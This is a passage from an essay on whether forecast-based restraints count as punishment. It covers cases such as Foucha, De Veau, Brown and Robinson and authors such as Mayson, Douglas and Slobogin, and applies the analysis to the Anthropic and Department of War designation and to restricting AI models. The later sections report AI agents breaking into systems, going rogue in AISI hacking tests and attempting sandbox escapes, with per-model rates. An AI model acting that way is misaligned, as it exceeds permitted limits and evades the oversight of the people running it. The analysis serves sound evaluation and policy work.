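The Court set a firmer limit in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Terry Foucha had also been acquitted by reason of insanity. Within a few years he showed no sign of mental illness, but Louisiana kept him confined because he was still dangerous. A majority held that the state could not do this. Justice Byron White wrote that allowing it would be only a step away from replacing the existing criminal system with confinement for dangerousness. The detention was unlawful even though it was not punishment by the test of length.

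The test misleads when the gravity of the act is evidence of how much harm to expect. A regulator might suspend a pharmacist for longer over mislabelled opioids than over mislabelled vitamins, purely because the first mistake could kill someone if she repeated it. The length of the suspension would then rise with gravity although nobody was measuring blame. A better test is often whether anyone can change the length later. A court has good reason to treat a verdict about the past as final, since what happened will not change, but that reason does not apply to an authority worried about danger, because danger changes over time.

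### 4. Look at what the authority must prove

If the authority must find the agent to blame before restraining it, this suggests that the restraint is punishment. Kansas could commit people whom courts had found insane without finding them to blame, which suggests that the ground for commitment was forecast risk.

The evidence used at a hearing also helps show whether conduct or risk is the ground, because the two judgments need different procedures, as Mayson explains. A jury can in principle be certain that a man took a jacket and meant to keep it, so it makes sense to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody can prove a future event in this way. Deciding about risk means considering how bad the feared harm is, how likely it is within a given period, and whether something milder would prevent it, which calls for statistics and experts. American criminal trials mostly exclude evidence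 that the defendant is the sort of person who steals, because it might prejudice the jury, but that evidence is essential at a hearing about risk. If an authority claims to be managing risk but spends the whole hearing establishing who was at fault, its procedure does not match its claim.

A restraint that requires culpability can still be based on risk. Someone who deliberately poisoned a reservoir is more likely to do it again than someone who spilled a chemical by accident, so a finding of intent is useful evidence. A conviction is also an official record of what a person did that is easy to check and fairly reliable. Kennedy's defence of Alaska's register relied on the same idea.

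The absence of a fault requirement does not prove that a restraint is based on risk. Legislatures impose some fines without requiring fault, and an authority could drop the requirement to avoid the safeguards that come with it. Justice Stevens raised this concern in *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), where the Court held that proceedings to commit "sexually dangerous persons" were not criminal. He warned that if a civil label were enough, a state could write "an entire corpus of 'dangerous person' statutes" to shadow its criminal code.

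### 5. Ask what authority the restricting party claims

In 2015 Mayson proposed that courts classify a measure by the authority the state claims for it. A measure is punishment when the state "claims primary authorization from a judgment of culpability" and preventive when the claim rests mainly on a judgment of risk. Courts would largely accept the state's account, with some review for pretext. If a state gives both kinds of reason, a court could make the state choose one or decide for itself which was primary.

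On Mayson's test, all ordinary criminal sentences count as punishment, whatever the judge hopes they will achieve. So does a federal programme that allows judges to deny grants, contracts and licences to people convicted of drug offences, since the government describes it as an alternative to more traditional punishments. Most bars on jobs and housing count as preventive, because governments defend them as protection for clients and neighbours. Ferzan's preventive interference, which the previous section treated as probably not punitive, counts as punishment here, because the state's authority comes from the person's culpable plans. The result depends only on the source of the authority the state claims, even though the threat alone determines the amount of force.

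*De Veau v. Braisted* (1960) applied a similar test to a professional ban. In 1953 New York tried to reduce corruption on its docks by forbidding anyone to collect dues for a waterfront union with a convicted felon among its officers. De Veau, an official of a longshoremen's local on Staten Island, lost his post because he had pleaded guilty to attempted grand larceny in 1920. He argued that the law punished him retroactively. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in the lead opinion, asked whether the legislature aimed to punish past activity or whether the restriction was "a relevant incident to a regulation of a present situation", and concluded that it was the latter. Investigators had found what he called "impressive if mortifying evidence" that ex-convicts contributed to corruption on the docks, and the law made exceptions for people who obtained a pardon or a certificate of good conduct.

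The Court had taken a much harder line in *Ex parte Garland* (1867), which concerned an oath that kept former supporters of the Confederacy from practising law in the federal courts. It held that barring people from a profession for what they had done could only be punishment. The best way to reconcile the two cases is probably to ask how relevant the past conduct is to the work. Having supported the Confederacy has little bearing on whether a man can draft a contract honestly, while past dishonesty has some bearing on whether he should handle union money. But an ordinary larceny 36 years earlier is rather less relevant than the Court's general evidence about the docks implied.

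Murray (2020), in *Are Collateral Consequences Deserved?*, rejects this way of sorting restrictions. He argues that a concern for public safety does not show that a measure is merely regulatory, because incapacitating dangerous people is a traditional purpose of punishment. He thinks many of the bars that follow a conviction are undeserved extra punishment under a civil label, and that reformers would limit them more effectively by asking whether people deserve them. His point about public safety is correct, and it is a good reason to look at a restriction's ground instead of its purpose. But a legislature could pursue safety without relying on guilt, so the point does not show that these bars are punishment.

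Mayson also thinks calling these bars punishment would backfire. Everyone subject to them has a conviction, and a convicted person cannot object in principle to being punished. If the bars are not punishment, that person can still demand that the state justify them. Nor does Mayson think courts can identify punishment by how heavy the burden is. A year's income tax can cost far more than a $50 fine for a minor assault, but only the fine is punishment.

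This is the easiest of the five tests to manipulate. Its main practical value is that it holds an authority to the reason it gives. An official who says "we are only managing risk" has accepted that the restriction should end when the risk does, and the other tests show whether the restriction does end then.

### Running the tests on three measures

The first column of the table below describes a lifetime ban from a profession after any felony conviction, with no exceptions, like the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Hawker*.

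The second concerns debarment, by which a US agency excludes a company from federal contracts. Section 9.402 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires agencies to use it only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". The third is a life sentence under a three-strikes law. Gary Ewing received one under California's law, with no chance of parole for 25 years, for stealing three golf clubs after earlier convictions for burglary and robbery. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *Ewing v. California* (2003).

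| Test | Lifetime professional ban | Debarment of a contractor | Three-strikes life sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it lapse if the risk goes? | No. Points to punishment | Often. Officials weigh new managers and better controls, and can end it early | Not for decades. Points to punishment |
| Would the authority restrict an equally dangerous agent that had not done the act? | Partly. Incompetence can also cost a licence, but nobody screens for equal risk | Largely. Officials must turn down any bidder they do not find "responsible", including one that lacks money or skill | No. Points to punishment |
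| What does the length follow? | Neither. It is for life in every case | Both. It should match the seriousness of the cause, usually up to three years, and an extension needs more than the original facts | The offender's record, more than the latest crime or present danger |
| Must anyone find culpability? | Yes, through the conviction | Not always. A history of poor performance can be enough | Yes, beyond reasonable doubt |
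| What authority does it claim? | Protection of the public | Protection of the government | Guilt, with incapacitation as a purpose |
| Overall | Doubtful | Mostly preventive | Punishment |

Debarment does fairly well on these tests as a restraint based on risk, though the link between its length and the seriousness of the misconduct leaves some suspicion that it is based partly on past conduct. A company could reasonably ask why its exclusion should last three years if it dismissed everyone responsible in the first month. Under the regulation, officials may shorten the exclusion in such a case, so the strength of the objection depends on how often they do.

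The three-strikes sentence is punishment, but that does not make it deserved. Robinson objects that such laws make courts impose more punishment than the offence warrants because legislators are worried about future offences. A defender could reply that a repeat offender is more blameworthy, but it is hard to see how that could make 25 years a deserved sentence for Ewing, who stole three golf clubs and had already served his sentences for earlier crimes.

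The professional ban is the hardest case. An exception for people with a certificate of good conduct, like the one available under the New York waterfront law, would change the ban's result on the first test, and the state could easily offer it. If a legislature rejected that exception without giving a reason, the rejection would be stronger evidence that the ban is a punishment than anything in the ban itself.

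### How the tests fail

The tests are least helpful when an authority has more than one ground. The first two work like an experiment in which someone removes one possible cause at a time, and they give a clean result only if a single cause is at work. There are four possible patterns:

| If the risk goes | If the act never happened | Likely ground |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction ends | Restriction stays | Danger |
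| Restriction stays | Restriction ends | Guilt |
| Restriction stays | Restriction stays | Either one is enough |
| Restriction ends | Restriction ends | Both are needed, or something besides blame explains why the act matters |

Suppose a school bars a former teacher who hit a pupil, and would bar him either as a sanction or as a precaution. If he were no longer dangerous, the school would still bar him, which makes the ban look punitive. If he were dangerous but had never hit the pupil, the school would also bar him, which makes the ban look preventive. Both impressions are accurate. Mayson asks which ground is primary, which gives a court an answer to record, but the headteacher may never have ranked her reasons.

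The stated purpose of a restraint may also differ from its real one. Officials who detain people before trial say they are preventing crime, so the practice should at least prevent more harm than it causes. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tested this by asking people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. But in a study of one widely used risk tool, even the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. By the respondents' valuation, the court would be inflicting forty harms as bad as an aggravated assault to prevent about one.

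Rearrest figures miss unsolved crimes, but even if the true rate of violence were five times higher, the ratio would still be eight to one. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that the current system seems to punish people before trial. They suspect that officials give less weight to a detainee's suffering than to a victim's, perhaps because they assume the detainee is guilty.

A poor fit between a restriction and its stated purpose does not by itself prove that the restriction is based on blame. Some of these defendants are in jail only because a judge set bail that they could not afford, perhaps without meaning to detain them. Others may be there because judges fear bad publicity if they release the wrong person. Mayson makes the same point about laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting. It is hard to believe that these people threaten the integrity of elections, but the legislators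 might have wanted to keep certain groups from voting rather than to punish anyone.

Finally, a restriction can fail the second test, by sparing an equally dangerous agent that has done nothing, for reasons unrelated to blame, such as fair warning. A bank might promise its customers that it will withdraw an overdraft only after two missed payments. To keep that promise, it leaves alone a customer who is just as likely to default but has missed none. The bank's ground is still risk, and the missed payments determine only when it may act.

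Another practical reason is the cost of finding the other dangerous people. This cost is small in Mayson's figures, but they concern detention, and she notes that the cost of arrest matters more when the restraint is cheap. If the state could prevent the same assaults by monitoring people for $1,000 each instead of detaining them for $40,300 each, monitoring someone already in custody would be worthwhile at a risk of about 0.8 percent ($1,000 ÷ $119,812). Adding $900 for finding and arresting a person would raise the threshold to about 1.6 percent. An authority that lightly monitored only people it had already caught could therefore be sparing others at the same risk for purely practical reasons.

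A stricter test rules out cost and lack of warning as explanations. Suppose the authority found an equally dangerous agent at no cost and after the same warning, but that agent had not done the act. If the authority would still leave that agent alone, it needs another explanation of why the act matters, and blame becomes much harder to rule out as the ground for restraint.

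## Restraint of agents who have done nothing

Claim B, that a forecast-based restriction is never punishment, looks strongest for quarantine. Suppose a health officer confines a traveller who may be infected. He does not accuse her of anything, he would confine anyone else with the same exposure, and he lets her go once she can no longer infect people.

Most people think that locking up a dangerous offender is quite different from quarantine. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2019) asks whether it is. He defines preventive detention as holding offenders who have already served all the punishment they deserve, to stop them from offending again. Like quarantine, it protects others by confining people who do not deserve to be confined. Yet scholars who object to preventive detention have mostly not discussed quarantine.

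Douglas considers two claims that might explain the silence: that preventive detention is typically worse than quarantine in at least one respect (*Soft Moral Difference*), and that it always is (*Hard Moral Difference*). He leaves the soft claim open because it depends on how states run the two practices, but argues that the hard claim is false.

One argument for the hard claim is that an official finding of dangerousness carries more stigma than an official finding of infection. Douglas replies that some infections, such as HIV, also carry a heavy stigma, which can even be moral because people associate some diseases with drug use or unprotected sex.

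A more promising argument is that criminal justice must not make people suffer more than they deserve. But the traveller does not deserve her confinement either, so a defender of the hard claim must explain why this limit applies to prisons but not to health officers. One answer is that part of a criminal court's job is to give people what they deserve. Douglas responds that the main reason for the limit is to stop the state from punishing innocent people and punishing minor offenders harshly, and this reason does not depend on what an institution is for. Another answer is that health officers are badly placed to judge desert. Douglas says they should then assume that people in quarantine do not deserve it, which is nearly always true. They also cannot leave desert to the courts, because courts do nothing to make up for undeserved time in quarantine.

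Douglas seems right that desert does not separate quarantine from preventive detention. He suggests that the limit desert sets comes from a general rule that the state must not make people suffer more than they deserve, but that rule would also condemn many taxes and lockdowns. More plausibly, desert limits only the burdens that an authority imposes *as* deserved. Quarantine would then not breach the limit, and neither would detention that really is preventive. Someone who objects to a particular detention on grounds of desert would have to show that it is punishment in disguise.

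Another objection is that preventive detention is disrespectful because the danger comes from the detainee's own choices, so the state should reason with him instead of caging him like an animal. Douglas replies that the state also treats drivers much like dangerous animals when it puts barriers down the middle of motorways, and nobody takes offence. The state can also offer the detainee therapy, which treats him as someone who responds to reasons. Douglas accepts that detention can be disrespectful when it rests on an exaggerated view of someone's failings, or on factors such as age and sex for which nobody is responsible.

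His argument assumes that offenders do not forfeit any rights by committing crimes. If forfeiture theories are right, preventively detaining a convicted person may be easier to justify than quarantine, but quarantine is still the right comparison for someone who has done nothing.

### Two Supreme Court cases

Archie Brown was a San Francisco longshoreman and an open member of the Communist Party whose union local elected him to its executive board. A federal law of 1959 made it a crime for a party member to hold union office, or for a former member to do so within five years of leaving. Congress wanted to prevent political strikes. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the law down five to four. It held that the law was a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes particular people without a trial.

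The government argued that the ban was preventive and so could not be punishment. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that it would be "archaic" to limit the definition of punishment to retribution. States imprison criminals partly to keep them from doing more harm, but imprisonment is still punishment.

Five years earlier, in *De Veau*, the Court had allowed New York to keep convicted felons out of waterfront union posts. So the Court treated a ban on people who had not been convicted of any crime as punishment, but not a ban triggered by a crime. Someone who holds both A and B would have predicted the reverse.

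Warren's argument defeats any version of B that relies on purpose. It does not show that the ban was based on guilt, as the working definition of punishment requires. His main objection was that Congress had decided for itself which people were dangerous, instead of writing a general rule and letting the courts decide whom it covered. That is a good objection, but it applies equally whether a legislature is predicting what people will do or judging what they have done. *Brown* therefore refutes B as a claim about American law at the time, but not as a claim about punishment under the working definition.

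In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court reviewed Lawrence Robinson's conviction for being "addicted to the use of narcotics". A Los Angeles police officer had seen needle marks on his arms. The jury could convict him for his condition alone, without finding that he had used drugs in the city, and the offence carried at least 90 days in jail. The Court held that punishing him for the condition was cruel and unusual. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold.

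The case shows that a state can punish someone without proving that he did anything. It does not quite refute B, because California charged Robinson in a criminal court and treated his addiction as an offence, and did not claim to be acting on a forecast.

Chief Judge David Bazelon, of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., came closer to making this an argument against B in *Cross v. Harris*, a case Dershowitz (1973) describes in *Preventive Confinement*. Cross had pleaded guilty to one count of exhibitionism, which normally carried at most ninety days, but he could have been confined for life under the city's sexual psychopath law. Bazelon argued that locking someone up for a mere propensity is "punishment not for acts, but for status". Judge Warren Burger answered in dissent that Cross had admitted to recent acts.

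Bazelon's principle would make quarantine punishment too, since an infection is also a status. The *Robinson* Court did not go that far, since it said that a state could confine addicts for compulsory treatment. A jail and a treatment centre might hold the same addict because of the same condition, so the state's purpose in holding him, not his status, must be what makes jail punishment.

### Telishment and punishment in advance

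In his 1955 essay *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher John Rawls imagined officials authorized to frame an innocent man during a crime wave whenever they think his conviction will deter others. He called this "telishment". He argued that such an institution would be hard to justify even by its consequences, because nobody could tell whether a convicted man was guilty and little would stop officials from abusing the power.

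Telishment is a burden that officials impose on someone they know has done nothing, because they forecast that convicting him will deter crimes. Whether it is punishment depends on whether its ground is the officials' actual reason or the one they give the public. On the working definition, they are only pretending to punish him, because their actual reason is the forecast. But they tell the public that he is guilty, which makes it punishment on Mayson's test, which is based on the authority the state claims. The two definitions seem to conflict here, but the innocent man has the same complaint under either.

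The philosopher Christopher New raised a different puzzle in 1992. Suppose a motorist tells the police that he will speed tomorrow on a remote road, where they will be unable to catch him afterwards. The police are certain that he means it and fine him today. New saw no injustice in this. Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the motorist is still innocent today, and that respect for him requires leaving him the chance to change his mind, however sure the police are. In 2007 Smilansky argued that compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for choices that earlier causes determined, have no principled reason to wait if the motorist's choice is already settled and he will be to blame for it.

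The advance fine is imposed for a wrong that has not happened yet. Hart's definition of punishment requires an actual or supposed offender, so it would exclude the fine. A definition that ignored timing would include it, and the fine would then be a counterexample to B, but only in a world where the police can be certain of the future.

The puzzle is more useful for assessing the complaint that preventive detention is punishment in advance. The fine is fair, if it ever is, only if the motorist goes on to speed, whereas preventive detention succeeds only if the detainee does not commit the crime. A state that locks a man up to prevent an assault cannot also be punishing him for that assault, because if the detention works, the assault never happens. It might still be punishing him for something else, such as an earlier crime it could not prove.

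### Forecasts used as a pretext

In the 1960s a Nevada court committed Monte Dodd to the state hospital as mentally ill. When he sought his release, the hospital's superintendent testified that Dodd was not psychotic and so was not mentally ill under the law, though another psychiatrist disagreed about what the law meant. The judge ordered Dodd confined indefinitely and sent him to the state prison instead of the hospital. Dershowitz shows from the trial record that the hearing proceeded on the assumption that three years earlier Dodd had hit an old farmer with a crowbar, poured gasoline over him and set him alight. No court had ever found that he did it. The superintendent recalled that, when the original choice was made between prosecution and commitment, a judge had told him that Dodd would leave the penitentiary in a year or two, but that "if he went to the state hospital he would be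 in forever".

Someone who had done this to a farmer would be dangerous, so the forecast had a real basis. But it also let Nevada confine Dodd without proving the crime, and for much longer than a conviction would have allowed. Officials would have had reason to prefer the forecast whether they wanted to punish him or only to restrain him.

Michigan's experience suggests that B can do harm when courts use it as a test. In 1937 the state passed a law for committing "sex psychopaths" that applied only to people convicted of certain sex offences and gave them a jury trial. The next year the state's highest court held that the law was criminal, partly because it required a conviction, and struck it down for trying people twice for one crime. The legislature then passed a new version that covered anyone *charged* with any crime, offered a single jury trial only to those who asked for it, and was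 placed in a different part of the statute book. The court upheld it as civil. Requiring less proof of past wrongdoing made the law look more like a forecast, but it also made the law harsher.

The most prominent recent dispute over a possible pretext is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department can exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", which one relevant statute defines as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The definition concerns only what might happen, so the department does not have to prove past sabotage.

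In late 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered that it be designated a risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The department formally designated it a risk in early March under two separate statutes, and a different court has ruled on each designation.

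Nobody disputes that Anthropic's refusal prompted its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April court order that describes the refusal as the impetus. The courts disagree, however, about the ground for the designation.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation before it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of military operations. In court, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it could not show that Anthropic had any access to models already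 in use. It argued instead that it no longer trusted the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Officials had also behaved as if they were not afraid. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law to compel Anthropic to supply the department because it was essential to national security. The morning after the formal decision, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

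On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 the other way on the parallel designation. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

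Katsas treated the refusal as evidence, because a supplier that objects to some uses of its product has a motive to build the product to resist them. The California judge saw the refusal as closer to the offence itself, because the government resented it and the company's public criticism. Katsas's inference has some force, but a company that writes its limits into a contract is unlikely to sabotage its product, and even a reasonable fear of sabotage may not be why the government acted. The evidence of pretext is strongest for the order to contractors, which covered business that had nothing to do with the military. Stopping that business would do very little to protect a military system from sabotage. The evidence is weaker for the decision to remove Claude from the department's own systems, which a cautious buyer might have done anyway. The California judge accepted that the department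 was free to choose another supplier.

### Past conduct inside the forecast

Cases of pretext are hard to spot because almost all honest forecasts also rely on the past. Dershowitz calls it a truism that the past is the best predictor of the future, and argues that preventive confinement is almost always based on some past act. He thinks the useful questions are whether the law defined the act in advance, who has to prove it and to what standard, and whether it affects the length of confinement.

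Statistical tools have not changed this. Slobogin (2021) reports in *Preventive Justice* that about half of American states use risk tools in sentencing or in allocating correctional resources. Most of these tools rely heavily on criminal history. The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool described earlier, uses the defendant's age and eight factors about the current charge, other pending charges, past convictions, missed court dates and past sentences to jail or prison.

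So a forecast-based restriction often includes a conduct-triggered one. Suppose two defendants of the same age face the same charge, and a court detains one of them because his old convictions gave him a higher risk score. This does not make the detention punitive, since old convictions can be evidence of risk. But he has the same reason as a doctor barred from practice for a felony to ask how his past affected the decision. The score makes his question harder to answer, because the judge sees a number and may never learn how much each conviction added to it.

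Removing past conduct from risk forecasts would not obviously be an improvement, since it would leave factors such as age, sex, poverty and mental illness. Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, observes that many common risk factors are either impossible to change or very hard to change without help. A forecast that ignored everything a person had done would be the least connected to blame, but it would also leave him least able to avoid restraint by behaving well.

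### Requiring an act first

An English statute of 1361 let justices of the peace require people of bad reputation to find "sureties", others who would guarantee their good behaviour. Those who could not find any went to jail. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone praised this practice as "preventive justice", which he thought required reasonable grounds for fear but no crime. In *Everett v. Ribbands* (1952), Lord Justice Denning insisted on proof of "something actually done", saying that otherwise a man would be punished for what he might do in future.

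Denning's word "punished" is doubtful, for the reason given in the discussion of the advance fine, but there is a good case for his rule. According to Dershowitz, the justices used sureties largely against people they suspected of past crimes. These included people who "live idly, and yet fare well", presumably because the justices assumed they were thieves. Requiring proof of some act makes it harder to lock people up on a hunch like that.

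Slobogin defends a modern version of the rule. He would let the state detain someone preventively only if that person has committed a crime or has done something that makes one imminent, even when the forecast is highly accurate. If the state knows that a man is a psychopath and belongs to a gang committed to defending its territory, it might be almost certain that he will soon be violent, but Slobogin would still make the state wait until he does something of this kind. He would also require the law to define in advance both the conduct that permits restraint, such as stalking, and the conduct that the restraint is meant to prevent, such as assault.

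He gives two main reasons for requiring an act. Without that requirement, officials could intervene at whim. And if conditions alone could justify detention, even law-abiding people would feel pressure to avoid any situation, however innocent, that statisticians had linked to crime. The requirement is close to Hart's idea of a choosing system, since it lets people avoid restraint by controlling what they do.

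The obvious objection is that the rule could leave the gang member free to harm his victim. Slobogin points out that almost everyone whom officials consider a serious risk has probably already committed a crime, so the rule would seldom protect a truly dangerous person from restraint. That answers the objection, but it also suggests that the rule is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If an old shoplifting conviction satisfied it, the state could detain a great many people on little more than a forecast. The rule needs some link between the act and the feared harm, which Slobogin explicitly requires only when the act is not a crime.

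Quarantine is a harder problem for the rule. Slobogin counts an infected person's entry into a public place as imminently risky conduct. But a health officer may want to confine a traveller before she goes anywhere, and it seems absurd to make him wait, probably because an infection can spread without anyone choosing to spread it. The argument for waiting is that people should have the chance to choose well, and that chance matters much less for a traveller who might infect others by breathing. A later section covers whether a capability threshold for AI models, which also applies before a model has done anything, is more like quarantine or more like detaining the gang member.

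An act requirement limits when an authority may impose a restriction, as the bank's promise about overdrafts limits when the bank may act. It does not turn the restriction into punishment, because the authority need not blame the agent.

### What survives of B

A restriction whose real ground is danger is not punishment. None of these cases refutes that, but the working definition makes it true almost by stipulation. People usually want B to support a stronger claim, that a restriction is not punishment if the authority presents it as a forecast. That claim is false, since Michigan's legislature could meet its condition by moving a statute to another part of the code.

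A restraint may be unacceptable even if it is found not to be punishment. During the Second World War the United States interned 110,000 Japanese Americans to protect itself against espionage and sabotage. Dershowitz calls this the most striking American example of pure preventive detention, because the government ignored what they had done, their loyalty and even their age. When the supposed danger passed, the government tried to justify holding them longer by citing their neighbours' hostility.

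Some people who supported the internment surely wanted to punish the Japanese for the war. But the policy, which confined small children as security risks, would have been a terrible injustice even if every official had sincerely feared sabotage and nobody had blamed the internees. Showing that it was not punishment would therefore be no defence.

Mayson would have courts weigh the feared harm against the liberty that restraint takes away, and ask whether something milder would work. Quarantine law has a similar standard, under which health officers are supposed to use the least intrusive measure that will work and to offer treatment. Some writers would also compensate people in quarantine for what they lose. Congress did this for the internees in 1988, more than forty years after the camps had closed, when it apologised and provided $20,000 for each survivor.

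## How much one incident shows, with a worked calculation

A developer that treats a break-in purely as evidence has to decide how strong that evidence is. It can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, if it can estimate three probabilities: how likely it seemed before the test that the model was dangerous, how likely a dangerous model is to cause such an incident, and how likely a safe model is to cause one.

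### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer about to test a model called Alder believes that 5 percent of models like it have a reckless disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to do harm in pursuit of a task. Testing finds an incident in 60 percent of reckless models and in 2 percent of the others, which cause one by mistake.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are reckless, and testing catches 30 of them, along with 19 of the other 950. If Alder causes an incident, it is one of these 49 models, 30 of which are reckless, so the chance that Alder is reckless is 30 ÷ 49, or about 61 percent.

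In symbols, let D mean that the model has the disposition and I mean that testing catches an incident. P(D | I) is the probability of D given I. Bayes' rule is:

P(D | I) = P(I | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(I | D) × P(D) + P(I | not D) × P(not D)]

= (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 0.61

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 60 percent to 2 percent. An incident is 30 times as likely from a reckless model as from a careful one, so it multiplies the odds of recklessness by 30, from 1:19 to 30:19. An incident that both kinds of model were equally likely to cause would not help the developer tell them apart, however much damage it did.

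Suppose a reckless model has a 30 percent chance of doing serious harm in future and any other model has a 1 percent chance. Before the test, Alder's forecast risk was 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.5 percent. After the incident, it is 0.612 × 0.30 + 0.388 × 0.01, or about 18.8 percent. The risk is more than seven times as high, though Alder will probably still do no serious harm.

### A sibling, a faulty test and a stronger model

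Birch is a sibling of Alder, meaning it came from the same training. Like Alder, it had a 5 percent chance of being reckless before the incident, and if Alder is reckless, there is a 50 percent chance that Birch is too. These figures imply that Birch's chance is about 2.6 percent if Alder is not reckless. After Alder's incident, the chance that Birch is reckless is 0.612 × 0.50 + 0.388 × 0.026, or about 32 percent. Although Birch has done nothing, its forecast risk is now about 10.2 percent, four times what it was the day before.

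Then the developer finds a fault in the test that gave even non-reckless models a 30 percent chance of causing an incident. A reckless model was therefore only twice as likely as any other to cause one. The probability that Alder is reckless drops to 9.5 percent, and its forecast risk drops to 3.8 percent. Even if the fault had made every reckless model cause an incident, the risk would be only 5.3 percent. If the developer keeps Alder offline but would not do the same to an untested model with a 3.8 percent risk, it is not basing the restriction on the evidence.

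Cedar is a much stronger model that nobody has tested. Its chance of doing serious harm is the ordinary 2.45 percent, but the harm would be ten times as bad as Alder's. If serious harm from Alder counts as 1, Cedar's expected harm is 0.0245 × 10 = 0.245. Alder's expected harm, after an incident in a sound test, is 0.188. A developer that cares only about expected harm should worry more about Cedar.

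If Cedar is also Alder's sibling, as closely related to it as Birch is, Alder's incident raises Cedar's expected harm from 0.245 to about 1.02, more than five times Alder's own. A developer that restricts any model whose expected harm is above 0.5 would then respond to Alder's break-in by restricting Cedar, which did nothing, and not Alder.

This does not punish Alder. When past conduct is only evidence, restrictions will often fall on agents that did nothing and spare the one that did the act. A restriction that covers all the offenders and nobody else, as Alaska's register did, is therefore suspicious.

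### Who gets tested gets caught

The calculation assumes that the developer tested Alder once. If the test had found nothing, Alder's forecast risk would have fallen to about 1.6 percent. A model that nobody tests stays at 2.5 percent, and nobody sees it cause an incident.

To interpret a report of misconduct, readers also need to know how many tests were run. Suppose the developer runs ten independent tests and announces only that the model "caused an incident in testing". A model without the disposition has an 18 percent chance of causing at least one incident in ten tests, so the chance that this model is reckless is about 22 percent, rather than 61 percent.

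Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test 122 times across several models in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, 17 of the 19 cases of an agent going rogue involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from these counts whether Mythos 5 is more likely to go rogue than the other models tested without knowing how many of the 122 runs each had. The count also leaves out models that AISI did not test.

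Testers also decide how tempting to make the test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out what they can do. Anthropic (2026) says its simulations of 14 models from six developers show what turns up when researchers "actively look" for misbehaviour. These are sensible ways to find problems, but a developer that looks hard at its own models will have a worse record than one that does not, so basing restrictions on that record would give developers a reason to look less.

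### Whether misbehaviour carries over to other settings

The example assumes that Alder has one disposition that affects its behavior both in the test and in later use. If models had no such general tendencies, the 30 percent figure for future harm would be far too high.

The best evidence for a general tendency comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty under pressure and accepting correction. Another model scored the results, and human ratings of a sample mostly agreed with its scores. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.54, and a single common factor accounted for 60 percent of the variation. The exception was self-preservation, which had a weak negative relation to the common factor.

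A correlation of 0.54 is useful but far from decisive, because one behaviour would account for only about 29 percent of the variance between models on another. Petrova and Burden also warn that 24 models are too few for a study of 37 behaviours, and that the pattern may exist only because developers train against many faults at once. The common factor also tracks general ability fairly closely, so a bad score may partly reflect weak ability rather than recklessness.

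The results of Anthropic's own tests are less clear-cut. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The assessment included simulations that put eight models in similar situations. In one, the model had to complete a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it had an ordinary coding task that it could not finish without probing the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running.

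| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

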